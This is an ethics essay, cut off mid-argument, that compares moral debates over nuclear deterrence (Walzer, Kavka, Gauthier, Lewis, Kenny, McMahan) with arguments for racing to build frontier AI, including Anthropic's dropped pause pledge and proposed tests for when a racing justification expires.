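The ban on seeking superiority is the hardest condition for a racer to meet, because the point of racing is to get ahead or stay ahead. Leading American advocates are open about this. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies must defend their lead in computing power. In testimony to a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) discussed what American frontier developers would need to “remain dominant”. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?*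 (2026) summarises even Amodei's call for restraint as slowing down only to the extent that China won't catch up.

There was a good argument that nuclear deterrence didn't require superiority. As Quinlan explains, the penalty only has to be greater than the prize, even if the attacker does more damage than it suffers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conquering a country would bring an attacker a benefit of 10 and that nuclear retaliation would do it 1,000 in harm. If the chance of retaliation is above 1%, the attacker should expect to lose more than it gains. Doubling the defender's arsenal might lower that threshold to 0.5%, which would hardly ever matter. A country with a few submarines that an enemy can't find is therefore fairly safe, even if the enemy has ten times as many warheads.

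Defenders of racing reply that AI doesn't work like this. A warhead destroys a city however many warheads the other side has, but an AI defending a computer network has to beat the AI attacking it, so no fixed level of capability is enough. A small gap might also grow quickly, as Hendrycks and Khoja warn, and in Armstrong's model a narrow lead makes the leader less careful. When the newsletter ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he had arrived at his views on export controls after years of warnings about racing, he answered that the two weren't really opposed and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched.

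This reply may be right that equal capability gives no stable balance. But John Paul II accepted deterrence "based on balance". If AI allows no balance, his acceptance doesn't extend to AI, let alone permit seeking superiority. A racer would need a different defence, probably that its own dominance is a lesser evil than its rival's. That defence may succeed, but it requires people to trust the winner, which nuclear deterrence never required of the Russians or the Americans.

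A lead also protects only one side. If Americans are safe only when they are ahead, so are the Chinese, and they can't both be ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. China might resort to sabotage before the advantage was complete, and the leader would be tempted to use its advantage before it ran out, so a lead may be no more stable than a balance.

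A nuclear power that fell behind in AI would still be hard to attack, as Fearon argued, and Nye thinks the oceans remain opaque enough to hide its submarines. The claim that only a lead in AI can protect such a country therefore depends on AI being able to find those submarines or stop their missiles. If AI were close to doing so, the country would have a strong reason to worry about falling behind. But AI with that ability would also be the equivalent of the first-strike weapons the bishops opposed.

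The reply is most convincing about safety. A developer or country that is ahead can slow down without being overtaken, so some lead may be useful even to one that doesn't want to dominate. The bishops' rule would then limit how big the lead may be and what its holder may do with it. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, put China's best models several months or more behind America's. The Anthropic paper cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the usual demands for AI safety would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If these figures are even roughly right, the United States could be much more cautious than it is now and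 still stay ahead.

Amodei's rule comes closer to sufficiency than a demand to stay dominant, because it treats the lead as something that can be given up for safety. But unless someone says how small the lead may get, a government can always decide that it isn't yet safe to slow down. Individual companies have less of a lead to give up, and Anthropic and OpenAI were about level in November. Anthropic's old policy of staying near the front without leading was closer to the bishops' idea of “enough” than its present position is.

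The bishops never said how many warheads were enough, but they named types of weapons they would oppose no matter which side deployed them. An AI developer could similarly publish a list of systems it won't build even if a rival might.

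## When does a temporary justification run out?

John Paul II accepted nuclear deterrence “in current conditions”. This was an interim justification, which holds only for a limited time while people look for a way out. It requires an emergency serious enough to excuse something normally forbidden, no better way to deal with that emergency, and some reason to expect the emergency to end. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin, but the blizzard doesn't justify her still living there in July.

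The case for keeping a terrible weapon during an emergency depends on how long the emergency is expected to last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the weapon carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and that giving it up carries a one-time risk of 5%. Keeping it is safer if the emergency ends within about five years. Over three years the total risk is about 3%, but over forty years it is about 33%. Nobody knows in advance how long an emergency will last. If the people in charge expect at every review that it will end in three years, they could keep the weapon for forty years through a series of decisions that each seemed right at the time.

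### Walzer's supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known account of such emergencies in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He holds that armies must never deliberately kill civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrows from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and far worse than ordinary defeat. His main example is Britain's bombing of German cities. Walzer thinks, very reluctantly, that the bombing may have been defensible while Britain stood alone against the Nazis and had no other way to strike at Germany. That justification weakened once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting too, but the raids grew heavier, and most of the German civilians they killed died after the emergency had passed.

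Walzer then applies the idea to nuclear deterrence. He accepts that threatening to destroy cities is wrong, but argues that nuclear weapons have put everyone in constant danger, so that “supreme emergency has become a permanent condition”. He thinks deterrence is a bad way of coping with that condition, but perhaps the only practical one. He adds that nuclear states must take opportunities to escape, even risky ones.

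One objection is that emergency measures become ordinary policy if the emergency never ends. Walzer allows an exception to the rule against killing civilians because the exception is rare and short, but an exception that applied every day for decades would replace the rule.

Walzer has a decent reply. The danger can be both imminent and permanent, because missiles can arrive within half an hour on any day of any year. A climber stuck on a ledge for a week is likewise in danger all week, but we would expect the climber to spend that time looking for a way down. If an emergency has no natural end, only the search for an exit keeps the justification temporary, and a state that stops searching loses that justification.

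People who defend racing usually expect superintelligence within a few years, so their emergency looks more like Britain's in 1940 than like the Cold War. That helps their case, since a short emergency can excuse more. The trouble is that under Plan C, the emergency ends when the careful company releases a superintelligence, which is the event everybody feared.

### How the Catholic Church withdrew its acceptance

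The American bishops accepted deterrence under strict conditions in 1983 and kept that judgement when they reviewed it in 1988. By the time they returned to the subject in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, the confrontation that had excused deterrence was over. Steinbruner and Wigg-Stevenson (2012), in *Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence*, note that the bishops still reaffirmed their position, put no time limit on it, and didn't demand that governments transform the policy they had inherited.

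Steinbruner, a security scholar, and Wigg-Stevenson, a Baptist minister, think the morality of deterrence depends on the alternatives available at the time. During the Cold War, strategists saw deterrence as the only barrier to nuclear attack and Soviet expansion. By 2012 the two men thought a better arrangement was technically feasible, in which states would move their warheads into monitored storage and keep the right to reactivate them, as long as everyone could see them doing it. They admit that no government was discussing this, and that a badly managed effort to eliminate nuclear weapons could be more dangerous than a stable balance.

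They also noticed that among officials in Washington and Moscow, deterrence had started as an assumption and become “an elemental truth not open to meaningful doubt”. That change is a useful warning sign. People who hold a temporary justification should be able to say what would end it, and if they can't, they have probably stopped treating it as temporary.

The Vatican withdrew its acceptance of nuclear deterrence in stages. In 2014 the Holy See submitted a paper, *Nuclear Disarmament: Time for Abolition*, to a conference in Vienna. It recalled that the Church had accepted deterrence provisionally, as a step toward disarmament, and argued that the nuclear powers had come nowhere near meeting that condition. Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons in 2017, and in Hiroshima in November 2019 he called it immoral. In August 2025 his successor, Leo XIV, urged people to reject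 the illusion of security founded on mutual assured destruction, in a message for the eightieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing.

The Vatican withdrew its acceptance of nuclear deterrence mainly because the nuclear powers had failed to look for a way out, so it didn't have to show that the world had become safe. That argument still works when a new threat appears, as one did when Russia invaded Ukraine. But acceptance with no end date, though easy to give, is very hard to take back. The Church took more than twenty years after the end of the Cold War to do so, and no nuclear state disarmed as a result.

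Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear danger, thinks the moral case has expired for secular thinkers too. In her 2023 reply to Nye, *The Myth of “Just” Nuclear Deterrence*, she accepts his five maxims as an excellent framework but argues that nuclear states meet none of them. She also thinks the world has changed too much for the old calculation to hold. There are now nine nuclear arsenals, hackers might interfere with warning systems, and leaders may have only minutes to react. She thinks an accident or false alarm is now as likely to start a nuclear war as a deliberate decision, and that deterrence does nothing to stop accidents.

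Her most interesting argument is that deterrence, which was supposed to allow time for disarmament, becomes the reason not to disarm. Deep cuts to arsenals, a promise never to strike first, and taking missiles off high alert would all reduce the danger, but officials reject them because each would make the threat less believable.

This overstates the history, because the nuclear powers got rid of the great majority of their warheads while deterrence was still official policy. But most of those cuts came after the political conflict had eased, so deterrence may allow an exit but doesn't seem to produce one.

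### The scientists who feared a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, lost its original justification much faster. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and many physicists joined the Allied work because they feared Hitler would get a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, reasoned that the Allies needed one only as a deterrent in the strict sense, so that Hitler wouldn't dare to use his. Early in 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the weapon.

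Germany gave up in 1942 on building a bomb in time for the war, but the Allies didn't know this. An intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read the captured papers of a leading German physicist and concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one. The Allies had full confirmation by April 1945, when Alsos found the Germans' unfinished reactor in a cave. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army colleague how wonderful it was that the Americans wouldn't have to use their own bomb, and the officer answering that if they had the weapon, they would use it.

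Rotblat explained his departure in a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project". In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, which removed his reason for being there. He asked to leave and was out by Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, though they were the people who most needed to hear his argument.

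According to Rotblat, those who stayed gave several reasons. Many were curious whether their calculations were right and wanted to see the test before they debated what to do with the bomb. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. Robert Wilson, who called a meeting at Los Alamos to discuss the bomb's effect on civilisation, remembered J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, arguing that they should continue because the founders of the United Nations had to know that such a weapon existed before they designed the peace.

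Some of these reasons are serious. An invasion of Japan could have killed an enormous number of people. But most of the scientists hadn't joined for these reasons, which appeared just as the original one disappeared. The physicist Richard Feynman later said that his own moral failure was forgetting why he had started. He had joined because of the German danger, and when Germany surrendered, about ten weeks before the first test, it didn't occur to him to reconsider.

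Amodei has always had more than one reason to build AI, which isn't dishonest. If China turned out not to be racing, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, he would still have his other reasons and could carry on as before. But while the benefits of AI might justify building it, they don't justify building it as quickly.

### How Anthropic's position changed

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left about two years later. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes three stages in Anthropic's view of its own purpose. At first the company wasn't sure it should do capabilities research at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see it as desirable to push toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

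Zarkesh's explanation depends on the people involved having good intentions. People who believe their company is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and therefore to compromise on whatever might make it fall behind. He also thinks Anthropic has an incentive to distrust its rivals, since the better OpenAI's intentions look, the harder it is for Anthropic to justify its own speed. Steinbruner and Wigg-Stevenson found the same habit among nuclear planners. Officials could simply assert that an enemy was hostile by nature, while doubters faced a burden of proof they couldn't meet.

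This is one former employee's account, but Anthropic's published safety policy has changed in a similar way. In 2023 the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy had a footnote letting Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

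In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge altogether because, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company added that “although this situation has not yet arisen, it looks likely enough” to prepare for. This history gives Walzer's critics a clear example. In two and a half years, an exception for emergencies became an exception for competition, and then the company gave up the rule because it expected competition to get worse.

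Anthropic has a real defence for the change. Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, that the federal government had shown little interest in safety, and that no company could meet some of the strictest safeguards alone. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments “if competitors are blazing ahead”. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would be so burdensome.

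Amodei defended the change in October, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to Mowshowitz, he called it necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic's actions should count for more than its wording. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) lists some of the sacrifices that Amodei cited. For instance, Anthropic had its Mythos models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had better protections against hacking. Amodei thinks this delay probably used up much of a lead of several months.

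Flexibility is a good reason to rewrite the details of a safety policy but a poor reason to remove a promise to stop, because people make such promises to limit their own flexibility later, when stopping will be hard. In the discussion under Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one commenter recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered that he had always expected the policy to change dramatically and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. Both may be remembering correctly, but a promise doesn't bind a company that can drop it whenever it likes.

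Williams and Freund end up fairly sympathetic to the change. They prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep, and they like the new requirement to publish regular risk reports. They also say they had never thought a real pause was likely. That makes the change less of a loss, but it also means that two informed outsiders hadn't expected the industry's best-known stopping rule to lead to a pause.

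The rewrite also moved a threshold. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks once a model could fully automate the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. On 10 February Anthropic judged that its newest model hadn't reached that point, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, AI that could compress two years of progress into one. The timing doesn't prove anything about motives, and Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the model's risks, but a company can't use a limit to decide when to stop if it moves the limit when it gets close.

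Some of Anthropic's later decisions went in the other direction. On 30 November Amodei revealed that the company had delayed training, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Zarkesh gives the company much credit for delaying training and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. These steps weaken the case Anthropic made in February, because they show that it can slow down alone, at least for a while, without handing the future to the least careful developer.

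Circumstances had also changed by then. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and the heads of the main rival companies endorsed a slower pace in September. Zarkesh points out that OpenAI has since published closely guarded figures on how well its models predict text, which could help the companies agree on a common speed limit. None of this proves that the rivals would stop. But Anthropic dropped its pledge because rivals were racing ahead and nobody in government was interested, and both claims were weaker in November than in February, so if dropping the pledge was an interim measure, November was the time to review it.

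### Which tests could a racer fix in advance?

A racer who means to stop some day could publish the reasons for racing now, each with the observation that would defeat it:

| Reason for racing | What would end it |
|---|---|
| A particular rival is close to building superintelligence | Good evidence that the rival isn't trying, or is years behind |
| Nobody else will agree to stop | A serious rival halts, or accepts inspectors |
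| We can keep the system under control | A model reaches a stated capability before its safeguards are ready |
| The dangerous period will be short | A stated date passes, counted from the start of the race |

Rotblat applied the test in the first row. That test requires someone to investigate, as Alsos did, and report to people willing to act on the findings. A company that justifies its speed by pointing to China should say what it would expect to see if China weren't racing.

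The test in the third row is close to the pledge that Anthropic gave up, and the company's complaint about ambiguous thresholds applies to it too. The remedy is to decide beforehand that a developer should treat a model as above the threshold if it can't show that the model is below it. Anthropic did this with its safeguards against biological weapons and called the burden reasonable. At higher levels, following the rule could make the company lose its position in the race, so it would have to accept the rule before it knew the result.

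A rival that knows the deadline can wait for it, and the emergency may not be over when the deadline arrives. If Parliament had set a six-month limit in June 1940, Britain's emergency would have outlasted it. So permission to race should lapse by default, but people with no stake in the company should be able to renew it, for a shorter time at each renewal. If the first period is a year and each renewal lasts at most half as long as the period before it, the total can never exceed two years. A developer that still wanted to race after that would have to argue for it from the beginning.

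The tests also have to be hard to change. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a safety officer propose amendments, the board approves them after consulting a separate trust, and the company publishes them by the day they take effect. The February version took effect the day Anthropic announced it. A stricter rule would let the company tighten its limits at once but make it wait six months before loosening them. This would stop it from relaxing a limit just because its newest model was about to reach it.

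## Can it be right to intend what it would be wrong to do?

The American bishops conditionally accepted nuclear deterrence, but in the same letter they said that nobody may intend to kill innocent people as part of a strategy for deterring nuclear war. It is hard to hold both views, because a nuclear threat seems to need people who would carry it out. Such people have a conditional intention, a settled plan to do something if certain circumstances arise. They plan to destroy the enemy's cities if the enemy attacks, and they hope it never will. Philosophers spent much of the 1980s arguing about whether it is wrong to have such a plan if it would be wrong to carry it out.

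The wrongful intentions principle holds that it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, what one knows it would be wrong to do. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka, who named the principle, remarks in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that philosophers rarely argue for it because it seems obvious. Thinkers as different as Aquinas, Kant and Bentham appear to have accepted it.

He gives three reasons for its appeal. If a man sets out to commit a murder and fails only because his victim has a fatal heart attack first, we think he is as bad as a murderer. If he plans the murder and then changes his mind, we say he has corrected a fault, which implies that the plan was a fault. We also tend to treat an intention as the first part of the act and judge the two alike. Conditional intentions seem to be no better. Someone who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult, and fails to do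 so only because the neighbour happens to stay polite, is about as bad as if he had done it.

Some plans are acceptable only because they are conditional. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), the philosopher Anthony Kenny points out that we may intend to imprison a man if a court convicts him, but not whatever the court decides. The conditional intention is acceptable because it is acceptable to imprison him after a conviction. If an act would still be wrong when the condition was met, Kenny thinks it is also wrong to intend it conditionally.

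### Kavka's special deterrent situation

Kavka asks us to imagine a nuclear power, N, with an equally powerful enemy. Its leaders believe that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent an attack, and that a bluff would probably leak. They also know that retaliating after an attack would kill millions of innocent people and might even finish off the human race. He says that N is in a "special deterrent situation" if its leaders correctly and reasonably believe four things:

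1. They probably have to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
2. The intention would very probably prevent it.
3. The offence and the threatened retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do roughly as much as the offence, or less.
4. If the offence happened anyway, they would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

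(He later loosened the third condition, so that it requires only that a sensible weighing of harms and probabilities clearly favours having the intention.)

Kavka also needs the moral assumption that when an enormous amount of human welfare is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results. Many philosophers would reject that, so he limits it to cases that meet three conditions. The stakes must be harms to avoid, not benefits to gain. People must be likely to suffer serious injustice unless someone takes the best option. And that option must carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. The last condition is meant to let absolutists, who think such acts are wrong whatever the consequences, accept his assumption. They can do so as long as their absolute ban covers only the evil acts themselves and not small risks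 of committing them.

In an invented example, an attack on N would kill 50 million of its people, and retaliation would kill 40 million civilians on the other side and save nobody. The chance of an attack is 10% if N's leaders don't intend to retaliate and 1% if they do.

| | No intention to retaliate | Intention to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 10% | 1% |
| Deaths if the attack comes | 50 million | 90 million |
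| Expected deaths | 5 million | 900,000 |

Forming the intention saves 4.1 million lives on average. But if the attack comes, carrying out the intention adds 40 million deaths and achieves nothing. The intention would reduce expected deaths as long as it kept the chance of an attack below about 5.6%. Forming it also moves some of the danger onto the enemy's civilians, who faced no risk from N's weapons when N had no plan to use them and now account for 400,000 of the expected deaths.

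### The three paradoxes

From these materials Kavka derives three conclusions, each of which sounds absurd:

1. It can be right to form the intention to do something that one knows it would be wrong to do.
2. It can be right to form an intention that a rational and morally good person is unable to form.
3. It can be right for a good person to try to become a worse one.

The argument for the first is mostly contained in the table. Retaliating is wrong by definition in this situation, but forming the intention prevents a vast and unjust harm at a small risk, so by Kavka's assumption it is right. The wrongful intentions principle must therefore be false, at least in this case. Kavka explains that, under the principle, we judge an intention only by the act intended. That is usually fair, because most intentions affect the world only through the acts they lead to. But some also have what he calls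 autonomous effects, which occur whether or not anyone carries out the intention. A deterrent intention changes what the enemy does, and if it works, the intended retaliation never happens.

People usually intend to do something because they want to do it or want its results. But N's leaders want to *have* the deterrent intention, and may not want to act on it at all. So adopting it doesn't show that they desire evil, though it does show that they will accept some risk of doing evil.

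The second conclusion is that leaders who are both rational and good could not form the intention to retaliate. They know they would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. If they don't treat those reasons as conclusive, they aren't good, and if they do but are disposed to retaliate anyway, they aren't rational. They can promise themselves that they will fire, but Kavka thinks this is only trying to form the intention. A vengeful leader who doesn't care about foreign civilians would have no such trouble. This conflicts with the common belief that the right thing to do is whatever a good person would do in the same position.

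Kavka's third conclusion is that a good leader who still wants to protect the country has to become someone who could fire the weapons. He compares this to handing the weapons to someone else. Strategists had already suggested that a defender whose threats nobody believes could put a vengeful officer or an automatic machine in charge of retaliation. Kavka adds that the leader could instead rely on his own future self, after re-education has made him harsher. He distinguishes knowingly taking a risk of killing someone, as a driver does when speeding to hospital with a sick passenger, from taking a risk that one will later kill deliberately, as a gentle boy does when he joins a violent gang. A leader who sets out to become ruthless takes the second kind of risk.

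One objection is that a good person who tried this re-education would probably fail, and would do better to bluff. Kavka answers that a leader can do both, bluffing until the re-education works. He also notes that many leaders don't need re-education. If a government already has the ruthless intention, his argument implies that it might be wrong for its leaders to reform, because reforming would invite the attack.

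He thinks the first conclusion, taken alone, is a good reason to make an exception to the wrongful intentions principle. He finds it much harder to accept that virtue can stop people from doing right or that morality can require people to corrupt themselves, and he ends the paper by saying he sees no satisfactory way out.

In a later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he boils the problem down to three claims that can't all be true:

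- Retaliating would be wrong if deterrence failed.
- Forming the intention to retaliate is permissible, because nothing else reliably prevents the attack.
- If an act would be wrong in certain circumstances, it is wrong to form the intention to do it in those circumstances.

He thinks the American bishops seem to accept all three claims. Kavka gives up the wrongful intentions principle for cases like N's, and most of his critics give up one of the other two.

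### Gauthier's defence of retaliation

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in a 1984 paper, "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality", that if it is rational to adopt the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. He was concerned with what best serves a person's own ends, whatever they are, so his argument addresses whether it can be rational to intend what it would be irrational to do. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh, 2013) summarises his theory as holding that an act is rational if intending it was the best way to serve one's aims. The act can therefore be rational even if it does nothing but damage, judged by the person's own aims.

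This sounds more plausible than it should because most threats are part of a long series. A court that stops punishing burglars will soon see more burglary, so it has a reason to carry out each sentence. But after a nuclear war there may be nothing left to deter, and so no such reason to retaliate.

Kavka rejects all four arguments he finds in Gauthier's paper, including the following three. Gauthier says that if retaliation were irrational, rational people couldn't deter anyone. Kavka replies that they could, by first making themselves a little irrational. Gauthier objects that we would then have to call the same person both rational and irrational. Kavka sees no difficulty in that, since people are often rational at one time and irrational at another. Gauthier also holds that a rational person judges whole plans, not single acts. Kavka agrees up to a point, but thinks a rational person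 also drops a plan when it has failed and continuing it would be ruinous.

Gauthier's remaining argument is that people who carry out their threats fare better on average, because fewer people attack them. Kavka asks us to imagine an eccentric billionaire who gives fortunes to everyone with some mildly irrational habit. Picking up the habit might then be sensible, but the habit itself would be just as irrational as before.

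Kavka's main counterexample is a vial of toxin that would make you very ill for a day. Someone offers you a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but by the afternoon you already have the money and no reason to drink. If Kavka is right, an intention can be worth having even though the act isn't worth doing. Such an intention is also hard to form, because anyone who thinks ahead at midnight will see that they'll have no reason to drink in the afternoon.

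Gauthier later changed his mind. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts from two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. One will help with the first harvest only if his neighbour sincerely promises to help with the second. The neighbour is about to retire to Florida, so he gains nothing by returning the help once he has received it. Gauthier thinks he should return it anyway, because making and keeping the promise leaves him better off than harvesting alone. According to MacIntosh, the revised theory accepts a commitment only if the person expects to be better off carrying it out than if they had never made it. The neighbour's promise meets this condition, but a threat of nuclear retaliation does not, because a country that has been attacked and fires back is no better off than if it had never made the threat. Gauthier therefore concluded that it is irrational to retaliate or to sincerely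 intend to.

MacIntosh points out that people who want above all to prevent mass death can't rationally make the threat that would best prevent it, because of that very desire. He proposes that they first change what they care about, so that carrying out the threat would serve their new aims. This is very close to the self-corruption Kavka described, but MacIntosh considers it rational.

### Lewis on the benefactor and the fiend

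David Lewis (1984) sided with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*. He says that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. He admits that this seems too quick, because the same people would do both. If American deterrence really were of Kavka's kind, the officers in the submarines and missile fields would be protecting their country in the best way possible, but they would also be ready to massacre millions for no purpose.

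Lewis accepts that a person can have good and bad aspects, and thinks we can judge each of them without adding them up. We would need a single verdict only if we believed in a last judgement that had to send the whole person to heaven or hell. This is persuasive, but it doesn't help a young officer decide whether to accept the job. Lewis's view of the acts does help, since he thinks that forming the intention is right in a true case of this kind.

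Lewis then argues that no such case exists. He compares the puzzle to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven souls in exchange for yours. A Christian shouldn't agonise over whether someone who accepts is a hero or a damned soul, because the Devil has no power to buy and sell salvation. Lewis thinks nuclear deterrence is equally unlike the philosophers' story. Kavka's leaders know that retaliation would be useless, but a real president could never know that. He would know roughly how many bombs had exploded and where, but not how much of the country would survive, whether the enemy had more missiles to fire, or whether a counterattack would stop the war or make it worse. Firing back might be pointless slaughter, or it might be the only way to save the survivors.

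So Lewis thinks it is enough for a president to intend to strike back only if, and only as far as, it would be right at the time. That intention isn't wrong, and he says it provides "deterrence galore", because even a restrained nuclear counterattack would be dreadful, and the enemy couldn't be sure it would be restrained. America's much smaller arsenal of the late 1940s had apparently been enough to deter Stalin. If any officers did intend useless vengeance, Lewis would remove them at once, since they would endanger everybody and deterrence doesn't need them.

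Lewis's argument requires a counterattack that might do good without being a massacre. Kenny doubts that one exists. He cites a British government exercise in which hits on about five targets around the edge of London, and none on the centre, would have killed 5 million people within two months. He expects even an attack confined to military and economic targets in eastern Europe to kill tens of millions. Lewis could reply that nobody can be sure of this either, but a president who knows that a strike will kill tens of millions, and can only hope that it will help, is in a poor position to call it right.

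### Kenny, and Finnis, Boyle and Grisez

Other philosophers kept the wrongful intentions principle and gave up deterrence. Kenny doesn't think deterrence requires everyone involved to firmly intend to fire, since a president may have made no decision and what frightens the enemy is mostly that the weapons exist. But he thinks being willing to do something absolutely forbidden is as wrong as intending to do it, because calling something absolutely forbidden means that it isn't an option. And a country can use its weapons only if people throughout the chain of command are willing to fire them when ordered. Kenny considers the military profession honourable, and he finds it horrible that deterrence makes readiness for mass murder a mark of a good serviceman.

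He proposes asking anyone who defends deterrence what they would do if it failed. If they say the only thing to do would be to surrender, he considers them morally on his side and is happy to discuss risks and costs. If they say they would have to carry out the threat, he tells them they have murder in their hearts.

Kenny accepts that disarming is dangerous, chiefly because an enemy could force the country to surrender by threatening a nuclear attack. But he agrees with Socrates that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it. He also objects to people who speak of the "risk" that their own side will use its weapons, as if their side had no control over it. He compares them to a man who says he wants to end an affair but keeps going to places where he is likely to meet his lover.

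The Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez made the most thorough case of this kind in their 1987 book *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*. They argue that Western deterrence included a real intention to kill innocent people, both in tit-for-tat attacks on cities and in a final retaliation, and that such an intention is always wrong. They deny that good results could outweigh this wrong, because they think lives, liberty and justice can't be measured on a common scale. In their view, this makes the comparison that Kavka's assumption calls for impossible. They conclude that the West had to give up its deterrent even if the Soviet Union kept its own, and they admit that Soviet domination might follow.

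Kavka thinks that critics often test the principle on the wrong cases. One of them, James Sterba, compared deterrence to a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. The gunman hopes not to shoot, and the threat will probably work, but making it is clearly wrong. Kavka replies that the gunman isn't preventing any injustice. If you had stolen the money from him, and he needed it at once for an operation to save his child's life, it would be much less clear that he was wrong to threaten you. Kavka also says that Kenny never explains why a deterrent intention should be evil unless it is certain to succeed. That is a fair complaint against someone who weighs results, but Kenny would say that he isn't weighing them.

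### Bluffing and leaving the decision open

A government could avoid the problem if it could deter without any wrongful intention. It might bluff, by threatening retaliation while secretly resolving never to retaliate. Or its leaders might leave undecided whether they would retaliate, so that neither they nor the enemy would know. Kavka grants that bluffing is often a promising option, and that true special deterrent situations are therefore rare. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to President Kennedy, used "existential deterrence" to mean that large arsenals deter simply by existing, whatever anyone says about using them. If he was right, both bluffing and staying undecided look easier.

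Critics mostly answer that neither bluffing nor indecision describes any real arsenal. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, argues that the possibility of a president bluffing matters only if there is some reason to think that he is. He saw no sign that moral scruples held Ronald Reagan back, and he noted that the only leader ever to order a nuclear attack was an American president. Even a bluffing president would need officers who were prepared to fire, because the enemy would soon find out if people at every level were bluffing or undecided. The armed forces therefore select and train people who will fire when told to.

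Bluffing is even harder in a democracy, because politicians can't campaign on a promise to bluff. Citizens who vote for a deterrent are therefore authorising their leaders to intend to retaliate. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez similarly argue that, as a public act, the policy is a proposal to retaliate, which citizens and soldiers support as such, whatever their leader has privately decided.

Kavka sees little merit in leaving the decision open. If the leaders would fire when the time came, it is hard to see how putting off the decision makes them better people. He also worries that this approach is unreliable. An undecided government might deter a cautious enemy, but deterrence has to work every time, including against a reckless enemy leader who may come to power later. The Western democracies took years to understand what Hitler was, and Kavka thinks a similar delay in a nuclear world could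 be catastrophic.

He also considers a more principled policy, under which a country would retaliate only against military and economic targets far from cities. If the country announces this, the enemy can move its most valuable assets into cities. If the leaders keep it secret, their officers and citizens go on supporting what they believe is a plan for massacre, and only the leaders have clean consciences. A policy that deters less well could also lead to more deaths among the civilians it was meant to spare.

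### McMahan's better argument against deterrence

Jeff McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence, but thought that many of his allies opposed it for a bad reason. He breaks what he calls the Deontologist's Argument into three claims:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a country must threaten in order to deter.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, what it would be wrong to do.
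3. Any credible policy of nuclear deterrence requires the conditional intention to use the weapons.

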